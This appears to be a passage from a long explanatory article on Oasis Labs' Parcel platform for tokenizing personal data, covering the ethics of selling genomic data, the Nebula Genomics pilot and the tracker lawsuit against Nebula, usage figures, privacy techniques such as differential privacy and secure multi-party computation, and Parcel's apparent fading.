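Data tokenization treats data as something a person can own and sell. Lisa Lee, a former director of the US Presidential Bioethics Commission, disputed this in the Scientific American article *Some Medical Ethicists Endorse NFTs*, partly because people keep a claim to information after sharing it, unlike sellers of property. Patients also share custody of their records with the doctors who keep them. Kristin Kostick-Quenet, an ethicist who supports NFTs for medical data, conceded in the same article that someone could copy a database and trade it outside the ledger, where no token would record the sale.

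Confidential computing works well against copying as long as nobody ever gets a readable file, which means tokens can only grant the right to analyze the data. It may also require restrictions on trading the tokens. Zarchi and colleagues would restrict their genomic marketplace to qualified buyers and limit or ban resale, because otherwise the data could reach unvetted people. Parcel could have done something similar by naming the permitted users in a grant. But the more tightly an owner restricts who can use a token, the fewer people will want to buy it, and Oasis Labs was advertising these tokens as a way to connect data to wider cryptocurrency finance.

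Selling a genome can also expose the seller's whole family, who neither agreed to the sale nor got paid. According to Zarchi and colleagues, parents and siblings share up to 61% of their DNA, and even third cousins share up to 2.2%. In the SynBioBeta interview, Church responded that people already leave DNA on coffee cups, and that more secure sharing is probably better than what happens now. This reply is weak because a stranger would have to collect the cup and sequence the DNA on it, whereas a buyer gets the whole genome ready for analysis. A better reply is that donating a genome exposes relatives just as much as selling it does, so the objection applies to sharing in general. Payment still matters if it persuades people to share who otherwise would not.

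Koplin and colleagues argue that even small payments could be useful, because companies could direct them to people whom research has neglected. More than 75% of 23andMe's customers and 95% of the people in UK Biobank, a large medical database, have European ancestry. Higher payments could attract people of other ancestries. Koplin and colleagues consider whether payment might discourage people from donating for free, or tempt them to be careless with their medical histories, but conclude that no current objection is decisive. Their argument seems right as a case for allowing payment, but it is mostly about improving databases, and an extra $21 does not give anyone much of a stake in a data economy.

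People who have recently won larger sums for AI training data had a legal right to enforce. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 titles, to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case over pirated books. The judge had ruled that training on the books was lawful, so the money was for the pirated copies. Authors could claim it because of copyright, without needing a token. Genomes and bank records do not fit neatly into copyright or any other intellectual property category, as the lawyer Stephen Abreu explained to SynBioBeta, and putting them in a Parcel token would not have changed that.

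## What the pilots, usage figures and later record show

Nebula mainly used Parcel to run the genetic analyses that customers had already paid for, and this is the best documented of the pilots. The auction of Church's genome was a side project for the company.

### Nebula Genomics and its weekly reports

The Block reported the partnership in *Blockchain startup Oasis Labs partners with Nebula Genomics* on 21 September 2020. Nebula had begun selling a $300 whole-genome test earlier that year. Obbad said many people avoided genetic testing because they did not trust companies with their data, and promised that "Nebula will never store your plaintext DNA", meaning readable DNA data.

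According to Nebula Genomics' *Giving Users Control of their Genomic Data*, customers could opt in to Parcel when they registered a test kit on the company's website. Each week, Nebula generated new reports from the latest research for those who opted in. Before each analysis, Parcel checked the customer's permission against the policy on the Oasis Network and loaded the encrypted genome into an enclave, where Nebula's code compiled the report. Customers could see each use of their genome and revoke permission in Steward.

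Parcel suited this job because the analysis recurred, no human had to read the file, and customers who changed their minds could stop the next report without recalling anything. They still had to trust Nebula's code, for the same reason Bob had to trust Acme's. A laboratory also had to sequence the DNA before Parcel could encrypt the result, so Obbad's promise can only have covered what Nebula kept afterwards, and presumably only for customers who opted in.

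The pilot did not pay anyone. Nebula had dropped its plan for its own cryptocurrency, and Obbad said the company hoped to offer users small payments eventually. Sharing genomes with researchers, the most likely source of such payments, was also planned for later.

Obbad called the product "effectively ready to roll out", and the two companies planned to offer it to all customers within months. More than a year later, Oasis Network described Nebula as the first genomics company to have integrated with Parcel, in a post about Parcel's partners. The post describes the partnerships it covers as "in production or in beta" but doesn't specify which applied to Nebula. Neither company's account gives the number of customers who opted in, and it is unclear whether the research sharing ever started.

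### The lawsuit over Nebula's website

On 10 October 2024 a former Nebula customer, Antoinette Portillo, sued the company in a federal court in Illinois and asked to represent other customers in the state. The complaint, *Antoinette Portillo v. Nebula Genomics, Inc* (2024), by the lawyers Jon Loevy, Michael Kanovitz and Thomas Hanson, is about trackers. These are pieces of code from other companies that a website's owner installs to measure visits and target advertising. Portillo alleges that Nebula installed several and never asked customers for consent:

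| Tracker | Recipient | What it allegedly sent |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook pixel | Meta | That a customer had bought or registered a test kit, with their Facebook ID |
| Conversion Tracking | Microsoft | The same events, with a Microsoft ID |
| Clarity | Microsoft | Recordings of visits to the site, including test results |
| Analytics and Tag Manager | Google | The same purchases and registrations, and genetic information more generally, with a Google ID |

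The allegation about Clarity is the most serious. Clarity lets a site's owner replay a visit, including the visitor's clicks and typing. Portillo alleges that when customers opened their results, Clarity sent Microsoft details such as their likely testosterone level or their genetic predisposition to ADHD. For Meta and Google, the captured web traffic that Portillo's lawyers present covers only purchases and registrations. Sharing even that information could be unlawful, because Portillo reads the Illinois Genetic Information Privacy Act as forbidding companies from revealing that someone has taken a genetic test. The Act allows damages of at least $2,500 for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each reckless or intentional one.

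Portillo opened an account in March 2021 and last renewed in July 2022, so the membership overlapped with the Parcel partnership, but the complaint does not mention Parcel or Oasis.

Parcel could not have prevented the alleged disclosures. It controlled access to the stored genome and protected the analysis, but the finished report had to be readable in the customer's web browser. A tracker on the same page can copy what the page displays and send it elsewhere. Because the tracker does not request the genome from Parcel, Parcel could not have blocked or logged the copying. A customer who checked Steward would have seen only Nebula's authorised weekly analysis.

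The case has moved slowly. Bloomberg Law's *Nebula Genomics Online Tracker Suit Transferred to Massachusetts* (2025) reported in July 2025 that the Illinois court had transferred the claim against Nebula to Massachusetts, as Nebula's terms of use required. Portillo had accused Meta, Microsoft and Google of profiting unjustly from the data, but they were out of the suit "for now".

In March 2026 the Massachusetts judge, Brian Murphy, refused to dismiss the claim. Under Nebula's terms, Massachusetts law governs disputes, but Murphy held that this clause covered only the contract and did not block a claim under the Illinois Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nebula Genomics User Can Proceed With Genetic Privacy Lawsuit* (2026). Murphy also found that Portillo had described the transfer of genetic information in enough detail. At this stage a judge generally assumes the alleged facts are true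 and asks whether they would break the law, so the ruling does not establish that Nebula leaked anything.

Nebula told customers on its website, as quoted by Portillo's lawyers, that the solution for private DNA testing "lies in technology rather than policies". If the allegations are true, an ordinary policy against putting trackers on results pages would have protected these customers better than an enclave.

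### CryptoSafe: exchanges comparing notes on fraud

Cryptocurrency exchanges can catch more thieves by pooling what they know about hacks and scams, but as competitors they do not want to show each other their customers' data. On 27 August 2020, SiliconANGLE's *Binance and Oasis Labs form CryptoSafe Alliance to combat blockchain crypto fraud* reported that Binance and Oasis Labs were launching an alliance to share this intelligence through Parcel and the Oasis Network.

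Enclaves suit this well. For example, two exchanges could each submit a list of suspicious accounts to a program that reports only the matches, and neither would see the rest of the other's list. The alliance planned to begin with "post-mortem" analysis of past incidents and add real-time fraud detection later. It was looking for members and intended to vet them for the quality of their data.

Oasis Network was still promoting CryptoSafe more than a year later, in the post about partners. But the post does not give the number of member exchanges, cite a fraud that the alliance stopped, or mention whether the real-time service launched. Binance was also an investor in Oasis Labs, so its participation is weaker evidence of demand than a contract with an unconnected customer would have been. Because the data belonged to businesses, CryptoSafe would provide little evidence about whether individuals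 could control their own data or earn from it, even if it worked perfectly.

### BMW and differential privacy

In 2020 the carmaker BMW tested differential privacy with Oasis Labs. This is the noise-adding method that Song had listed among the unsolved problems. Its exact definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's records. A randomised computation M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

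```
Pr[M(D) is in S]  ≤  e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]
```

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one driver's records can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%, because e^0.1 is roughly 1.105. A standard method for counting drivers with some property under that limit adds noise with an average size of 10, which hardly matters in a count of 50,000 drivers but makes a count of 12 useless.

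The BMW test probably did not involve Parcel. According to one press report, it used a permissioned ledger, which only approved members can run, rather than the Oasis blockchain, where Parcel kept its policies and logs. Parcel's grants and compute jobs controlled which programs could use the data but did not add noise to the results, although a developer could have written a program that did. Oasis Network's post about Parcel's partners also does not mention BMW.

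The test looks more like a forerunner of PrivateSQL, another Oasis Labs product. Find AI List's *Oasis Labs*, an entry in a directory of AI tools, describes PrivateSQL as software that adds calibrated noise to its answers to questions about a whole database, so that a company's staff or outside partners can study user data without seeing individuals' data. The directory is a weak source, but its description fits BMW's test much better than Parcel's documentation does.

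### The other partners

Oasis Network's *Why Oasis?* also includes a case study of an unnamed Fortune 500 healthcare provider that supposedly used an "Oasis Labs-built API" to track and control patient data even after sharing it with others. The documentation shows that this is possible only if the recipients never download a readable copy. Because the provider is unnamed, outsiders cannot check what it did. No recognisable description of it appears in the post about partners either.

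That post claims over 20 partner companies and describes ten, including Nebula and CryptoSafe. Among the others, Personal.ai was using Parcel to build a conversational AI from each user's recorded memories and was in a "controlled beta". The Music Fund, which finances musicians, stored their streaming service logins on Parcel and estimated their future income inside its enclaves. This seems a good use, because an artist could get an estimate without giving a lender's staff access to their accounts.

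The remaining six were at quite different stages:

| Partner | Use of Parcel | Stage described |
|---|---|---|
| Genetica, a genomics company in Asia | Storing genomes and letting users control them | Control described in the future tense |
| Castalise | Letting drug companies try out datasets before buying | Working with Parcel |
| Ruyi Health | Recording patients' consent and protecting data from home monitors | In use |
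| Bitmark | Storing NFTs and personal data for data markets | Integrating |
| Auth3 | A platform for selling data | Built with Parcel's token features |
| SafeRate | Mortgages with lower payments in hard times | "Stay tuned" |

Genetica comes closest to Oasis Labs' promise that people would earn from their data. Its users reportedly received cryptocurrency and genetic insights for contributing their genomes. But the post gives no amounts and attributes only the privacy protections to Parcel, so Genetica may well have been paying people without Parcel. Auth3's platform was also meant to let people earn from their data, but the only product from it that the post describes is a collection of 999 AI-generated pictures of roses, sold as NFTs.

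### A million calls a month

The same post has the only usage figures for Parcel that Oasis published in any detail. It is undated, but it looks back on the past year's launch of financial apps on Oasis and expects more "in 2022 and beyond", so Oasis Network probably wrote it around the turn of 2021–22. By then, Parcel was handling:

- nearly 1 million API calls a month, or about one every 2.6 seconds
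- around 15,000 confidential compute jobs a month, or 500 a day
- close to 1 terabyte of users' data.

An API call is a single request from a program to the service, such as uploading a file or creating a grant. An app that keeps checking whether a job has finished can make dozens of calls. There were about 67 calls per job, so a million calls could come from fairly little real activity. One ordinary server could handle a request every few seconds.

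The job count is more informative because each job ran a program on somebody's data. Across 20 companies, 500 jobs a day is an average of 25 each. But Nebula alone could have accounted for all of them. If each Nebula customer's weekly update took one job, 15,000 jobs a month would cover about 3,500 customers.

A terabyte is small for a service that stored genomes. Sequencing one person's whole genome at the usual depth produces very roughly 100 gigabytes of raw data, so a terabyte would hold about ten people. Companies can save a lot of space by keeping only a list of the places where a genome differs from a standard reference. Such a list takes up about a gigabyte, or much less when compressed, and at a gigabyte each there would be room for about a thousand. Either way, this was enough for a working pilot, but tiny next to the data economy that Song had forecast. (The post writes "Tb", which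 strictly means terabits and would be an eighth as much, but it presumably means terabytes.)

These numbers show that developers used Parcel and that its enclaves ran jobs regularly. They don't separate real users from developers' own tests, or paying customers from free trials. They also don't include any income to individuals, a notable omission given that the post promotes selling data as one of Parcel's main capabilities.

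### The fairness project with Meta

Oasis Labs' best-known later project was with Meta and, as far as the published accounts show, did not use Parcel. On 28 July 2022 Meta announced a way to check whether its products treat people of different races equally without learning any individual's race. Meta's *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people’s privacy* (2022) names Oasis Labs as its partner, and Song said there that the company had "co-designed and built" the system.

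The system uses secure multi-party computation, in which several parties jointly calculate a result without showing each other their inputs. One way to do this is additive secret sharing, which splits each secret number into random-looking pieces that add up to it. Suppose that three universities hold the pieces, 1 means "yes" and 0 means "no", and all sums keep only their last two digits:

| | University A | University B | University C | Sum |
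|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person (yes) | 37 | 85 | 79 | 201 → 1 |
| Second person (no) | 12 | 60 | 28 | 100 → 0 |
| Each university's total | 49 | 45 | 7 | 101 → 1 |

Each university adds up its own column and reveals only the total. Together the totals show that one person answered yes, but even two universities working together can't tell who it was, because the missing piece could be any number from 0 to 99.

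Meta's version worked on a larger scale. Instagram users in the United States could volunteer their race or ethnicity to an outside survey company, which identified them only by random numbers. The company split the answers among institutions including Northeastern University, Texas Southern University and the University of Central Florida, and had to delete the originals within 30 days. Meta knew which account each random number belonged to but did not have the answers. To test a model, Meta sent the institutions the model's encrypted outputs. The institutions calculated the total for a chosen group and added noise for differential privacy. Meta could decrypt only this noisy total.

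Neither Meta's announcement nor Oasis Labs' account in *Privacy-Preserving AI* mentions Parcel, an enclave or the Oasis blockchain. Oasis Labs lists only cryptographic and statistical methods, and says the system can measure fairness for millions of users. People therefore had to trust that the institutions would not all combine their pieces, but did not have to trust Intel's hardware.

Song had chosen enclaves for Parcel partly because cryptographic methods were so slow. Meta's project largely avoids that problem by running the model in the ordinary way and using cryptography only to add up the results. Meta acknowledged that the method's complexity might at first limit the calculations it could do. The project supports Song's broader idea that an organisation can learn from data without receiving it. But the survey participants were volunteers, and Meta did not offer them tokens or a share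 of any proceeds.

### What became of Parcel

Oasis Labs last updated Parcel's public client code on 28 March 2022, according to *The official Parcel API clients*, an entry in Ecosyste.ms' index of open-source software, which last checked the code in January 2025. The main client is at version 1.0.0-beta.24 on npm, the JavaScript package registry, so it apparently never got a finished first release. A package for NFT marketplaces stopped at a release candidate, the stage just before a finished version. But npm's *@oasislabs/parcel-evm-contracts* page lists a related package of blockchain programs at version 2.0.1, so not all of the software stayed in beta.

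About a year after the last release, Socket, a company that checks software packages for security problems, recorded only 18 downloads of the Parcel client a week, and automated systems may account for many of those. By January 2025 the public code had gone nearly three years without an update, which would be strange for a beta product that Oasis Labs intended to finish. The lack of updates does not prove that Oasis Labs had closed Parcel, because old client code can keep working as long as the service behind it does.

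*Why Oasis?* also omits Parcel from a later list of ParaTimes, which names Sapphire, Cipher and Emerald as the three that the Oasis core team had built for general use. The omission may mean little, because Parcel was in beta and might not have qualified. However, the same page describes the Nebula and healthcare projects without naming Parcel.

Parcel has no known end date, and Oasis Labs does not seem to have published a prominent shutdown notice. It is unclear what happened to the data people stored there. Some of it may have been genomes, which stay sensitive for life, and the people who agreed to store them deserved to know whether Oasis Labs had deleted them or passed them on.

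Oasis Labs moved towards privacy tools for companies. *Privacy-Preserving AI* presents the Meta system as the company's showpiece, and Find AI List calls PrivateSQL its flagship product. DCVC, one of its investors, still describes the company by its Parcel SDK on an undated page, *Oasis Labs*, but the page may be old.

Song later co-founded Virtue AI, a start-up that makes security tools for companies' AI systems. On 25 June 2026, Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported that Song and two other co-founders were joining Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's main AI group. On 2 October, Gold's *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (2026) reported that Meta was letting go of the employees it had hired from Virtue AI, presumably including Song, because of clashing work styles.
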